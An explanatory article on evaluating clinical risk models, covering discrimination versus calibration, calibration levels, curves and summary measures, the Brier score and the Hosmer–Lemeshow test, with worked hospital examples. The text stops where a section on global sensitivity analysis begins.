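# Calibration and sensitivity analysis as requirements for clinical machine-learning models

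## Clinical risk models and the two requirements

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a patient has, or will have, some health outcome. Diagnostic models estimate the probability of a condition that is already present, such as a malignant tumour, while prognostic models estimate the probability of a future outcome, such as death within 30 days. In the United States, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% the year before, according to the federal office for health information technology (ASTP, 2025). Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, cite more than 300 published models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19, but add that very few reach routine practice.

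People often apply two requirements when judging whether a clinical risk model is fit to use. The model should be calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the rates at which outcomes occur in patients. Its output should also respond sensibly to changes in its inputs, which sensitivity analysis examines.

### From a patient's record to a decision

Imagine a woman of 70 who is about to go home after a hospital stay for pneumonia. She has heart failure, and she has visited the emergency department twice in the past six months. These facts are the input attributes. Age is a continuous attribute; heart failure (yes or no) and the number of visits are discrete ones. An invented model of a simple and common type, a logistic regression, might first add up a score:

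score = −6.0 + 0.04 × age + 0.3 × visits + 0.6 × heart failure

For this patient the sum is −6.0 + 2.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = −2.0. The model converts this score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), so her predicted risk of dying within 30 days is about 12%. A neural network or a random forest (a large collection of decision trees whose answers the computer averages) also turns a patient's attributes into a probability, but it contains many more numbers and has no formula that a doctor could check by hand.

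To act on a predicted risk, the hospital needs a decision threshold, the predicted risk at or above which it offers a patient some intervention. Suppose it sends a nurse to the home of every patient with a predicted risk of 10% or more. This woman, at 12%, gets a visit, and a man at 9% does not.

The choice of 10% contains a value judgement. Among patients whose risk is 10%, one will die for every nine who will not. A hospital that sets its threshold there is willing to make up to nine unneeded visits for each visit to a patient who would otherwise have died unattended. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, apply the same reasoning to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who use a 10% threshold accept up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours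 for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries, when asked for their thresholds, gave answers from 5% (19 unneeded operations per needed one) to 40% (three for every two). Van Calster and colleagues insist that the threshold should come from medical arguments of this sort, and they object to picking whichever cut-off maximises some accuracy statistic.

All of this arithmetic assumes that a predicted risk of 10% means 10%.

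### Ranking patients and getting their risks right

The most familiar measure of a model's quality, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not test that assumption. It measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The AUROC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

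Five invented patients are enough to show what this measure leaves out.

| Patient | After 30 days | Predicted risk | Predicted risk ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | died | 30% | 0.30% |
| B | alive | 20% | 0.20% |
| C | died | 12% | 0.12% |
| D | alive | 5% | 0.05% |
| E | alive | 2% | 0.02% |

Patients A and C died and B, D and E lived, which makes six pairs of one patient who died and one who lived. The model ranked A above all three survivors, and C above D and E but below B. It ranked five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. Dividing every risk by 100 keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But at a threshold of 10%, a nurse would visit A, B and C using the original risks, but no patients using the divided risks.

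Van Calster and colleagues make this point with ADNEX. In 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUROC was 0.91, meaning that it gave the woman with cancer the higher risk in about 91% of the roughly 200,000 possible pairs of one woman with cancer and one without. Dividing its output by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

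A model that ranks patients well can still overestimate their risk, and this can lead to unnecessary treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two British models for the 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease in two million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk and QRISK2 did not. At the traditional 20% threshold, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and Framingham 206. A health service that chose between the models by AUROC would therefore have treated nearly twice as many men because Framingham overestimated their risk.

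### Development, internal validation and external validation

A model's measured performance depends on which patients the developer tests it on. During development, or training, a computer calculates the model's numbers (such as the 0.04 for age) from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. The model usually performs better on those patients than on others because its numbers partly fit chance patterns in their records, a fault known as overfitting.

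Collins and colleagues show how much testing a model on the data used to fit it can overstate its performance. They took 20,207 injured patients from the CRASH-2 trial, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days, and fitted models with four genuine predictors and ten variables unrelated to the outcome. A model fitted to all the patients had an AUROC of 0.815. When they drew small samples (the smallest had 200 patients) and tested each model on the sample it was fitted to, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

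Internal validation tries to correct for this optimism using data from the same population. Developers commonly set aside a random part of the data for testing, but Collins and colleagues advise against this because a small dataset then leaves too little data to build or test the model, while a model built on a very large one overfits little anyway. They prefer methods that reuse all the data. In bootstrapping, for instance, the computer draws a new sample from the original patients, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and repeats every step of the model-building on it. It then compares the new model's performance on that sample with its performance on the original patients. The average difference over many repeats estimates the optimism, and the developer subtracts it from the original model's performance on the data used to build it.

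External validation tests a finished model on patients from another place, time or setting. According to *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025), internal validation deals with overfitting and reproducibility, while external validation deals with whether the model can transfer to new patients and benefit them. Neither establishes permanently that a model is valid. Collins and colleagues regard the phrase "validated model" as arguably misleading, because a validation study may well find that a model performs badly, and because performance will differ from one hospital or decade to the next.

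### Three meanings of "sensitivity"

The name of the second requirement, sensitivity analysis, can be confusing because medical researchers use "sensitivity" in three ways, and all three may appear in a single paper on a risk model.

In diagnostic testing, sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects. Machine-learning researchers call this recall. At a threshold of 10%, the original risks in the table above flag both patients who died, so sensitivity is 100%.

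In clinical trials, a sensitivity analysis repeats the study's analysis under different assumptions. For example, if statisticians first assumed that patients who dropped out fared like those who stayed, they might repeat the analysis assuming that the dropouts fared worse, to see whether the drug still appears to work. Guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, uses the term in this sense, for analyses that explore how robust a trial's conclusions are to departures from its assumptions and to limitations in the data.

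In engineering and environmental modelling, sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's inputs influence its output. In *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) trace this work to the 1970s and 1980s and argue that much of what machine-learning researchers call "interpretation" is a form of sensitivity analysis. They distinguish local analysis, which is done at a single point (for example, changing one attribute of one patient and holding the rest fixed), from global analysis, which varies the inputs together across their whole ranges.

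The sensitivity analysis requirement for clinical risk models concerns how a model's inputs affect its predictions. A model could detect every death at some threshold, and its developers could have re-run their study under a dozen assumptions, without anyone checking how the predicted risk changes with a patient's age or blood pressure.

### Wojtusiak's checklist

*Reproducibility, Transparency and Evaluation of Machine Learning in Health Applications* (Janusz Wojtusiak, 2021) proposes a checklist of ten things to report when publishing a machine-learning model in health, including calibration and sensitivity analysis. The paper criticizes researchers for reporting only the AUROC and similar scores, because models with very high scores still make mistakes that a human expert would spot at once. The checklist consists of experimental design, statistical evaluation, calibration, top predictors,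 global sensitivity analysis, decision curve analysis (which weighs the benefits and harms of acting on the model), explanation of the whole model, explanation of single predictions, how to share and run the model, and source code.

Under item 3, developers should calibrate their models and report calibration curves and measures. Wojtusiak's reason is that most models return a score between 0 and 1 that only resembles a probability. If a score of 0.2 were a real probability, 20% of the patients who receive it would have the outcome. The checklist uses "calibration" to mean adjusting scores to bring them closer to this. Most statisticians use it to mean the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcomes, which has several levels of strictness, and call the adjustment recalibration. The difference matters when reading a paper because a developer can adjust the scores and still get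 poor agreement in new patients.

Under item 5, developers should perform global sensitivity analysis for continuous and discrete attributes, report plots, and "analyze if models are stable". The explanation mixes several ideas, including how uncertainty in the inputs affects the output and how far the inputs would have to move before the result changed. Wojtusiak writes that, in practice, the aim is smoothness, meaning that "small changes to inputs cause small changes to outputs". The example is a plot of predicted mortality against age from Wojtusiak's own model, C-LACE2. The checklist sets no numerical limit on fluctuation, so two developers could look at the same plot and disagree about whether the model passes.

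This is one author's proposal, made in a conference paper. Wojtusiak writes that none of the criteria is new, that machine-learning researchers have long known them and often ignored them, and that the opinions in the paper are likely to evolve. Wojtusiak argues for all ten criteria and illustrates some of them, but does not test whether models that satisfy them serve patients better.

The two requirements also differ in how much support they have in other guidance. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of the guidance that uses ADNEX, includes a calibration plot among its four essentials. None of the four covers how a model responds to its inputs, but the guidance is about performance measures, so there was no particular reason to include this.

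### What "stable" can mean

Item 5 depends on the word "stable", and researchers use that word for properties that can come apart.

Wojtusiak means stability to input changes, where small changes in a patient's inputs cause only small changes in predicted risk. The invented logistic regression is stable in this sense. If the woman with pneumonia were 71 instead of 70, her predicted risk would rise from 11.9% to 12.3%. A random forest splits each attribute at particular values, so it could in principle give her 12% at 70, 19% at 71 and 13% at 72, and no doctor could explain why. Such jumps matter in practice because clinical measurements are noisy. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for assessing clinical AI models, includes a test that adds noise to one input at a time and checks whether the model's overall performance drops. This test can miss unstable predictions for individual patients, because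 overall performance can stay the same while their predicted risks change sharply in opposite directions.

A model is stable to retraining if a patient with the same record would get a similar risk had the developers trained it on another sample of patients, or with another random seed (the number that fixes the computer's random choices). Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated the effect of changing the sample by developing 1,000 models, each from a different sample of 100 people from the same population. One person with a true risk of about 0.5 received predicted risks from 0.14 to 0.85, depending on the model. All of these models were logistic regressions, which are smooth by construction, so a plot of risk against any input would have looked smooth for each model and would not have shown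 how much the predictions varied between samples.

Responsiveness means that the predicted risk rises when the inputs show a clearly worse condition. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested models on artificial records of severely ill patients. They found that models of in-hospital death failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in these records. The researchers had recalibrated their models before choosing the thresholds, so recalibration did not prevent this failure.

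A model can be well calibrated and smooth but still fail to identify the sickest patients. Suppose 12% of a hospital's patients die and a model gives every patient a risk of 12%. The model is perfectly calibrated, because 12% of the patients with that predicted risk die. Its output doesn't change when an input changes, and retraining on another large sample would give nearly the same number. The model would do well on item 3 and on the smoothness part of item 5, but it would also give a risk of 12% to a patient in septic shock. Its AUROC of 0.5 would reveal this failure. However, a model could keep a high AUROC if it ranked ordinary patients well and its predicted risk stopped changing with the inputs only for rare, very sick patients.

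Stability to input changes also conflicts with responsiveness to them. A good model's predictions should barely shift when an input change is trivial and should shift a lot when it is grave, and a developer cannot tell which it is from its size alone. A five-point drop in systolic blood pressure is usually noise and a sixty-point drop is an emergency, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide where between them the predicted risk should start to rise.

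## Calibration defined: levels, curves and summary measures

The mathematics of calibration is more settled than that of sensitivity analysis, but the term "calibration" refers to four conditions. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, rank them from loosest to strictest. In the table, x stands for a patient's input attributes, p for the risk the model predicts from them, and Y for the outcome (1 if the patient has it, 0 if not).

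| Level | Formal condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of p = P(Y = 1) | The average predicted risk equals the proportion of patients who have the outcome. |
| Weak | calibration intercept = 0, calibration slope = 1 | On average, risks are neither too high nor too low, and neither too spread out nor too close together. |
| Moderate | P(Y = 1, given p = r) = r, for every r | Of the patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10% have the outcome, and likewise for every other risk. |
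| Strong | P(Y = 1, given x) = p(x), for every x | Among patients with identical attributes, the predicted risk equals the proportion who have the outcome. |

A model that meets one level of calibration also meets every less strict level. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* uses "calibrated" to mean the moderate level, the most common definition.

Mean calibration compares only the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. A model whose predicted risks average 12% passes if 12% of patients die, even if it gave the high risks to the wrong people. Weak calibration also checks the spread of the predictions, but it summarises the relationship between predicted and observed risk in two numbers, the calibration intercept and slope, which can look perfect when the relationship is wrong. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients whose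 risk depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, then fitted a logistic regression that used the raw biomarker value. The calibration intercept was 0 and the slope was 1, as they always are for a logistic regression fitted in the standard way and tested on its own development data. However, a flexible curve of observed against predicted risk still strayed from the diagonal.

Perfect values in new patients are therefore suspicious. *Development of a short-term prognostic model for hepatitis B-related acute-on-chronic liver failure* reports a slope of 1.000 and an intercept of 0.000 in both the patients used to build the model and a separate validation group. These values are automatic in the first group but would be a remarkable coincidence in the second. It seems more likely that the researchers refitted or recalibrated the model on the validation patients before calculating them.

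The difference between moderate and strong calibration matters most to the individual patient. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a risk of 30%. Of the 100 with diabetes, 40 die, and of the 100 without it, 20 die. Overall, 60 of the 200 die, or 30%, so the model is moderately calibrated at this risk. It is not strongly calibrated, because 30% is too low for the patients with diabetes and too high for the others. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* notes that the risk among people with the same predictors can differ from the risk among people with the same prediction.

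### Why strong calibration is out of reach

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues call strong calibration utopian, and their simulations show how much data it would take even under ideal conditions. Their simulated patients had four attributes with three possible values each, which makes 81 kinds of patient. The researchers used the correct form of the model, so they had to estimate only five numbers. With 100 patients, they estimated one coefficient as −0.12 when the true value was 0.21. With 10,000 patients for development and another 10,000 for validation, the observed frequencies for the 81 kinds of patient still deviated from the diagonal. They fell almost exactly on it only when the researchers used 10 million patients for each step.

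In practice, developers do not know the correct form of the model, and there may not be one. They would have to model every nonlinear effect correctly, and every interaction in which one attribute changes the effect of another. Their measurements also contain errors, which may differ between hospitals. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues add that aiming for the fully correct model can encourage developers to build complicated models that overfit.

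It would also be impossible to confirm that a real model had reached this level. Once a model includes continuous attributes such as age and blood pressure, each patient may have a unique combination of values, and the observed frequency for a single patient is either 0% or 100%. In practice, researchers can instead check calibration separately in a few large subgroups, since finer ones soon become too small to be informative. In their guidance that uses ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues draw separate curves for premenopausal and postmenopausal women.

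Even strong calibration would not give each patient a "true" risk, because strong calibration is defined relative to the attributes in the model. A model that uses only age could be strongly calibrated even if patients of the same age had very different risks.

### A calibrated model that is useless

The constant model described earlier, which gives every patient the hospital's average risk, is the extreme case. Let π be the prevalence, the proportion of patients who have the outcome. The model predicts π for everyone, so the condition for moderate calibration becomes P(Y = 1) = π, which is true by definition. The model is also strongly calibrated relative to its own attributes, because it has none.

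A model can sort patients into groups by any rule, however crude, and still be moderately calibrated if it gives each patient the event rate of their group as the predicted risk. Calibration shows that the predicted risk is right for each group, but not whether the grouping is useful to a doctor.

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues prove that acting on a moderately calibrated model yields at least as much net benefit as treating everyone or treating no one. This guarantee is modest. Even the constant model, which assigns every patient the same risk, satisfies it, because using that model means treating everyone or treating no one.

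### Drawing a calibration curve

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients and the model gives only four different risks.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected events | Observed events | Observed frequency | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 12 | 3% | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| 15% | 300 | 45 | 36 | 12% | 8.8% to 16.2% |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 70 | 35% | 28.7% to 41.8% |
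| 60% | 100 | 60 | 75 | 75% | 65.7% to 82.5% |

A calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram, plots predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. Of the four points here, those for 5% and 15% lie below the diagonal because the model overestimated those risks, and those for 30% and 60% lie above it because the model underestimated them.

Most models give nearly every patient a different risk, so the analyst has to estimate the observed frequency at each risk level. The traditional method sorts patients by predicted risk, divides them into five or ten groups of equal size, and plots each group's observed frequency against its average predicted risk. The plot then depends on how the patients are grouped. If the hospital merged its two middle groups, it would have 500 patients with an average predicted risk of 21% and 106 events, an observed frequency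 of 21.2%. The new point would be almost on the diagonal, because an overestimate of 3 percentage points and an underestimate of 5 points would nearly cancel out.

This happens with real data too. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 groups of equal width, and got three drastically different diagrams.

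Smoothing avoids dividing patients into risk groups. Loess, or locally weighted regression, estimates the observed frequency at each predicted risk by fitting a regression to patients with similar predicted risks, giving the closest ones the most weight. Restricted cubic splines join several cubic curves end to end and keep the outermost pieces straight. The R package CalibrationCurves draws a loess curve by default and offers splines as an alternative. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues recommend loess unless the dataset has more than about 5,000 patients. Smoothing reduces the problem of arbitrary choices, but the analyst still has to decide how wide a neighbourhood loess should use or how many pieces the spline should have.

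Isotonic regression needs no such settings and assumes only that the observed frequency never falls as the predicted risk rises. The algorithm starts with each distinct predicted risk as its own group, then merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency drops. In the hospital's data the frequencies rise throughout, so it would merge nothing. But if 60 of the 300 patients at 15% had the outcome (20%) and only 30 of the 200 patients at 30% did (15%), the algorithm would pool them into one group of 500 with a frequency of 18%, and the curve would be flat from 15% to 30%.

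According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers: The Triptych* (2023), researchers have long used isotonic regression to recalibrate models but only recently to draw calibration curves. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, isotonic curves were closer to the true curve than those from any grouping scheme tested, at every sample size. They did not compare isotonic curves with loess or splines, the usual choices in medicine. Isotonic regression also assumes that the event rate never falls as predicted risk rises. If the patients with the highest predicted risks really did have fewer events than those ranked just below them, an isotonic curve would be flat where it should fall.

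A curve should also show how much of its shape could be due to chance. A confidence band surrounds the estimated curve and shows where the true one could plausibly lie. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal. To make one, the analyst simulates outcomes as if the predicted risks were correct, plots the resulting curve, and repeats this many times. A real curve that leaves the band is unlikely to have done so by chance. In the hospital's data, only the interval for the highest-risk group clearly excludes the predicted risk. The underestimate at 60% is therefore solid evidence of miscalibration, while the overestimates at 5% and 15% could be noise.

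The last element is a histogram of predicted risks along the bottom of the plot. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) include one for patients who had the outcome and another for those who did not. Without a histogram, a sharp bend at the right-hand edge can look like a serious defect when it is based on only a few patients. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* also notes this problem. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues suggest having at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it before drawing a flexible curve. The invented hospital has 193 events, just under the suggested minimum for patients with the outcome.

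### Measures of height and spread

The simplest numerical measure is the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio:

O:E = number of observed events ÷ sum of predicted risks

The hospital observed 193 events and the model predicted 20 + 45 + 60 + 60 = 185, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 1.04. The ratio is close to the ideal value of 1 because the model's errors mostly cancelled. It predicted 17 events too many in the two lower groups and 25 too few in the two higher ones.

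A ratio above 1 means that the model underestimates risk, since more patients had the outcome than it predicted. Published papers sometimes get this backwards. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* defines a ratio above 1 as overprediction.

The calibration intercept and slope come from logistic regressions on the model's own output. They use the logit, or log odds, of the predicted risk: logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). For the intercept a, the analyst fits

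logit(P(Y = 1)) = a + logit(p)

and for the slope b,

logit(P(Y = 1)) = c + b × logit(p)

The model underestimates risk on average if a is above 0 and overestimates it if a is below 0. The hospital's model has an intercept of 0.06, which agrees with the O:E ratio.

The calibration slope is 1.40. A slope above 1 means that the predicted risks are too close together, a pattern the O:E ratio did not show. The fitted equation converts the model's predictions of 5%, 15%, 30% and 60% into about 3%, 13%, 34% and 75%.

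A slope below 1 means that the risks are too extreme, which is the usual result of overfitting. With b = 0.5 and c = 0, a predicted risk of 90% would correspond to an observed frequency of 75%, and a predicted risk of 10% to one of 25%. *Perioperative risk scores* points out that such a model may still be reliable for patients at medium risk. (The direction is easy to confuse here as well. In the ADNEX guidance, the main text has it right and a supplementary table has it reversed.)

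The second equation has its own intercept, c, which some researchers report as the calibration intercept. The Ontario mortality study, for example, describes taking both the intercept and the slope from one regression. For the hospital's model, a is 0.06 and c is 0.53. A reader who mistook c for a would think the model badly underestimated risk overall, when it was off by 8 events in 193.

### Measures of distance from the diagonal

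Other measures average the gaps between predicted and observed risk without letting overestimates and underestimates cancel. The best known in machine learning is the expected calibration error:

ECE = sum over groups of (patients in group ÷ all patients) × |average predicted risk − observed frequency|

For the hospital this is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.042, an average gap of 4.2 percentage points. But if the analyst merges the two middle groups, the gap for those 500 patients shrinks to 0.002 and the ECE falls to 0.024. Merging all four groups would lower it to 0.008. No patient's predicted risk has changed, so an ECE means little unless the researchers also report how they formed the groups.

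The integrated calibration index (ICI) replaces the groups with a smoothed curve. If o(p) is the height of the curve at predicted risk p, then

ICI = average over patients of |p − o(p)|

Researchers often also report E50, the median of these gaps, and E90, the value that 90% of them do not exceed. A curve through the hospital's four points gives an ICI of 0.042, an E50 of 0.03 and an E90 of 0.05. The largest gap, 0.15, affects only the sickest 10% of patients.

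The ICI depends on the choice of smoother, much as the ECE depends on how the predictions are grouped. Smoothing can also be slow in very large datasets, so the Ontario researchers used 100 groups instead. Their version of the ICI is therefore an ECE.

The estimated calibration index (ECI) averages squared gaps, so large errors count for more:

ECI = average of (p − o(p))² ÷ average of (p − π)²

The ADNEX guidance divides the first average by the second, which compares the model's curve with the flat curve that would result if its predictions were unrelated to the outcome. For the hospital's model, this gives 0.0032 ÷ 0.0276 = 0.12. Other papers skip the division and multiply the first average by 100, which would give 0.32, so a reader cannot compare ECI values without knowing the formula. A low ECI does not guarantee good calibration. *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring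 systems* cites a value of 1.67 on the 0-to-100 scale for models that were not well calibrated, and advises plotting the curve even when the ECI is low.

None of the three measures shows the direction of the error. An average gap of 4 points could mean that too many patients are sent for surgery or too few. The ADNEX guidance rates the ECE, ICI and ECI as acceptable but inessential and recommends the curve itself, which seems right for judging a single model. A single number is more convenient for comparing many models, provided the analyst treats them all alike.

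### The Brier score and proper scoring

The Brier score compares each predicted risk with what happened to that patient, so it needs no groups and no smoothing:

Brier score = average over patients of (p − Y)²

A patient with a predicted risk of 60% adds 0.16 to the total if they have the outcome and 0.36 if they do not. The hospital's model has a score of 0.111, where lower scores are better.

The square matters. Suppose a patient's true risk is q and the model predicts p. The expected score is

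q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the prediction, and the first is smallest when p = q, so a model gets its best Brier score, on average, by predicting the true risk. Statisticians call a score with this property proper, and strictly proper if no other prediction scores as well on average. The logarithmic score, which is −ln(p) for a patient who has the outcome and −ln(1 − p) for one who does not, is also strictly proper.

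Many natural-looking measures are improper. If the score were the plain distance |p − Y|, its expected value for a patient with true risk q would be q + p(1 − 2q). When q is below 50%, this is lowest at p = 0, so the measure would favour a model that predicted no risk for a patient whose true risk was 30%. In simulations for the ADNEX guidance, Van Calster and colleagues compared the correct model with deliberately distorted versions of it. A version that doubled every logit and subtracted 1 had a lower (better) plain distance than the correct model, 0.291 against 0.354, but a worse Brier score, 0.212 against 0.177. Classification accuracy at a 10% threshold was even more misleading, at 41% for the correct model and 74% for one of the distorted versions.

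The ECE and ICI are not strictly proper, although the same guidance lists them and the ECI as strictly proper. With unlimited patients, both the ECE and ICI would be zero for the constant model as well as for the correct model. This argument does not cover the ECI, which as defined above is 0 ÷ 0 for the constant model. The problem presumably did not show up in the simulations because none of the ten distorted models was moderately calibrated. In samples of 1,000, the ECE can even be lower for the wrong model than for the correct one. The correct model's ECE averaged 0.033 because of chance variation within its groups. A model that predicted the true prevalence of 30.4% for everyone would put all the patients in one group, and by a simple calculation its ECE would average about 0.012.

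The Brier score avoids this mistake because it also reflects how well the model separates patients. When a model gives only a few distinct risks, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the weighted average of (predicted risk − observed frequency)² over the groups. Resolution is the weighted average of (observed frequency − π)², which is large when the groups have very different event rates. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), and it depends only on the patients. With π = 0.193, the hospital's model gives

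0.003 − 0.048 + 0.156 = 0.111

Now replace that model with one that gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 19.3%.

| Measure | Four-group model | Constant model |
|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.06 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1.40 | cannot be calculated |
| ECE | 0.042 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.111 | 0.156 |

The flawed model is much better than the constant model, even though the constant model has perfect values on every calibration measure that can be calculated for it. The constant model's slope has no unique value because its predicted risks do not vary. Its miscalibration and resolution are both zero, so its score equals the uncertainty, 0.156.

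The split also shows why the Brier score is a weak test of calibration. Miscalibration contributes only 0.003 of the hospital's score of 0.111. Yet the model gave the highest-risk patients a 60% risk, and 75% of them had the outcome. That error could change a treatment decision, but an analyst who looked only at the overall score would probably miss it.

Miscalibration can also outweigh discrimination. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined rain forecasts for Niamey from the European weather centre's ensemble, which they describe as world-leading. The forecasts contained information about which days would be wet, with a discrimination term of 0.044. But their miscalibration term was 0.066, so they scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for predicting the average frequency of rain every day.

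The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it can rank models differently from the ECE. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* compared four models for patients with schizophrenia. The hierarchical model had the worst ECE of the four (0.118) but the second-best Brier score (0.141). Its ECE was poor because its predicted risks were far too close together, as shown by its calibration slope of 2.69.

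The Brier score also depends on how common the outcome is. A constant model scores 0.25 when half the patients have the outcome and about 0.01 when 1% do, so a score of 0.05 could be excellent where the outcome is common and very poor where it is rare. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by comparing the model with the constant model, so that 0 means no better than constant and 1 means perfect. For the hospital, it is 1 − 0.111 ÷ 0.156 = 0.29.

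The three-part split is uninformative when every patient has a different predicted risk and forms a separate group. The observed frequency in each group is then 0 or 1, and the miscalibration term equals the entire Brier score. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that grouping patients restores an exact split, but of a slightly different score, the one the model would get if each patient's risk were replaced by the group average. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the isotonic curve to get an exact split of the original score. Their miscalibration term, the model's score minus the score of its isotonically recalibrated version, is never negative under any proper score.

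### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

Many medical papers report a significance test for calibration, usually the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. It divides patients into groups, typically ten, and calculates

H = sum over groups of n × (observed frequency − average predicted risk)² ÷ (average predicted risk × (1 − average predicted risk))

where n is the number of patients in the group. The larger the value of H, the less plausible it is that the gaps arose by chance. For the hospital's four groups, H is 17.2 and the p-value, using a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, is 0.002. The test correctly signals a problem.

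Suppose the hospital had tested the same model on 200 patients, in groups of 80, 60, 40 and 20, with 2, 7, 14 and 15 events. The observed frequencies are almost the same as before, and the model still predicts a 60% risk for the group of 20, 75% of whom have the outcome. But H is now 3.9 and the p-value is 0.42. It would be a mistake to report from this result that the model was well calibrated, because the study was too small to detect the fault.

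Very large samples cause the opposite error. Suppose there are a million patients in the same proportions, and the observed frequencies are 5.2%, 15.2%, 30.2% and 60.2%. H is then about 49 and the p-value is well below one in a million, although no doctor would treat anyone differently because of a gap of 0.2 percentage points.

In each case the p-value mainly reflects the number of patients. It does not show how large the miscalibration is, or whether the model's risks are too high or too low, and it depends on the choice of groups, as the ECE does. Van Calster and colleagues advised against the test in 2019, and the ADNEX guidance calls it outdated, but researchers still use it. The hepatitis B study reports p-values of 0.68 and 0.52 as support for the model's calibration, but a non-significant result cannot justify that inference.

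### Outcomes that take time or come in several kinds

When a model predicts 10-year risk, some patients leave the study or reach its end before 10 years have passed. The analyst cannot count them as events or non-events, because nobody knows whether they went on to have the outcome. Models of 30-day risk usually avoid this problem. For 10-year risk, the analyst chooses a time point and uses survival analysis, which accounts for incomplete follow-up, to estimate the proportion of patients at each predicted risk who have the outcome by then. The axes and the diagonal keep their meaning, but each curve applies to only one time point, because a model can be well calibrated at one year and badly calibrated at ten.

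Austin, Harrell and van Klaveren (2020), in *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for survival models*, extended the smoothed curve and the ICI to survival models. They found that when the prediction model was mis-specified, curves drawn with hazard regression, a flexible method, tended to be closer to the true curve. Competing risks complicate calibration further, because a patient who dies of a stroke, for example, can no longer die of cancer. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for competing risk models* handles this by plotting the probability of one outcome by the chosen time, and calculates the ICI, E50 and E90 from that curve.

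The calibration intercept and slope also change for the Cox model, the most familiar regression for survival data. This model estimates how much each attribute multiplies a patient's hazard (the rate at which events occur) but leaves the underlying hazard unspecified. According to the CalibrationCurves documentation, an analyst can still estimate a calibration slope by entering the model's score in a new Cox regression. That regression has no intercept, because the unspecified hazard would absorb any constant. A study that reports only the calibration slope of a Cox model has therefore not checked whether the model's predicted risks are too high or too low overall.

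Some models, such as the full version of ADNEX, predict more than two categories. ADNEX distinguishes benign tumours from four kinds of malignant or borderline ones. The usual approach is to draw one curve per category, plotting the predicted probability of that category against how often it occurs. This checks each category separately, so every curve can lie on the diagonal while the combinations of predicted probabilities are wrong, for the same reason that moderate calibration does not imply strong calibration.

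*Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2022) describes research on calibration as scarce for outcomes with ordered categories, such as no disease, mild disease and severe disease. A model can also be calibrated for each of several outcomes separately but not for their combination. If a model gives a patient a 10% risk of a heart attack and a 10% risk of a stroke, the risk of having at least one of them could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, depending on how often the two occur in the same people.

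## Global sensitivity analysis of continuous and discrete inputs

An analyst needs patients' outcomes to measure calibration, but most forms of sensitivity analysis require only the model. The analyst gives the model chosen inputs and records how the predicted risk changes.

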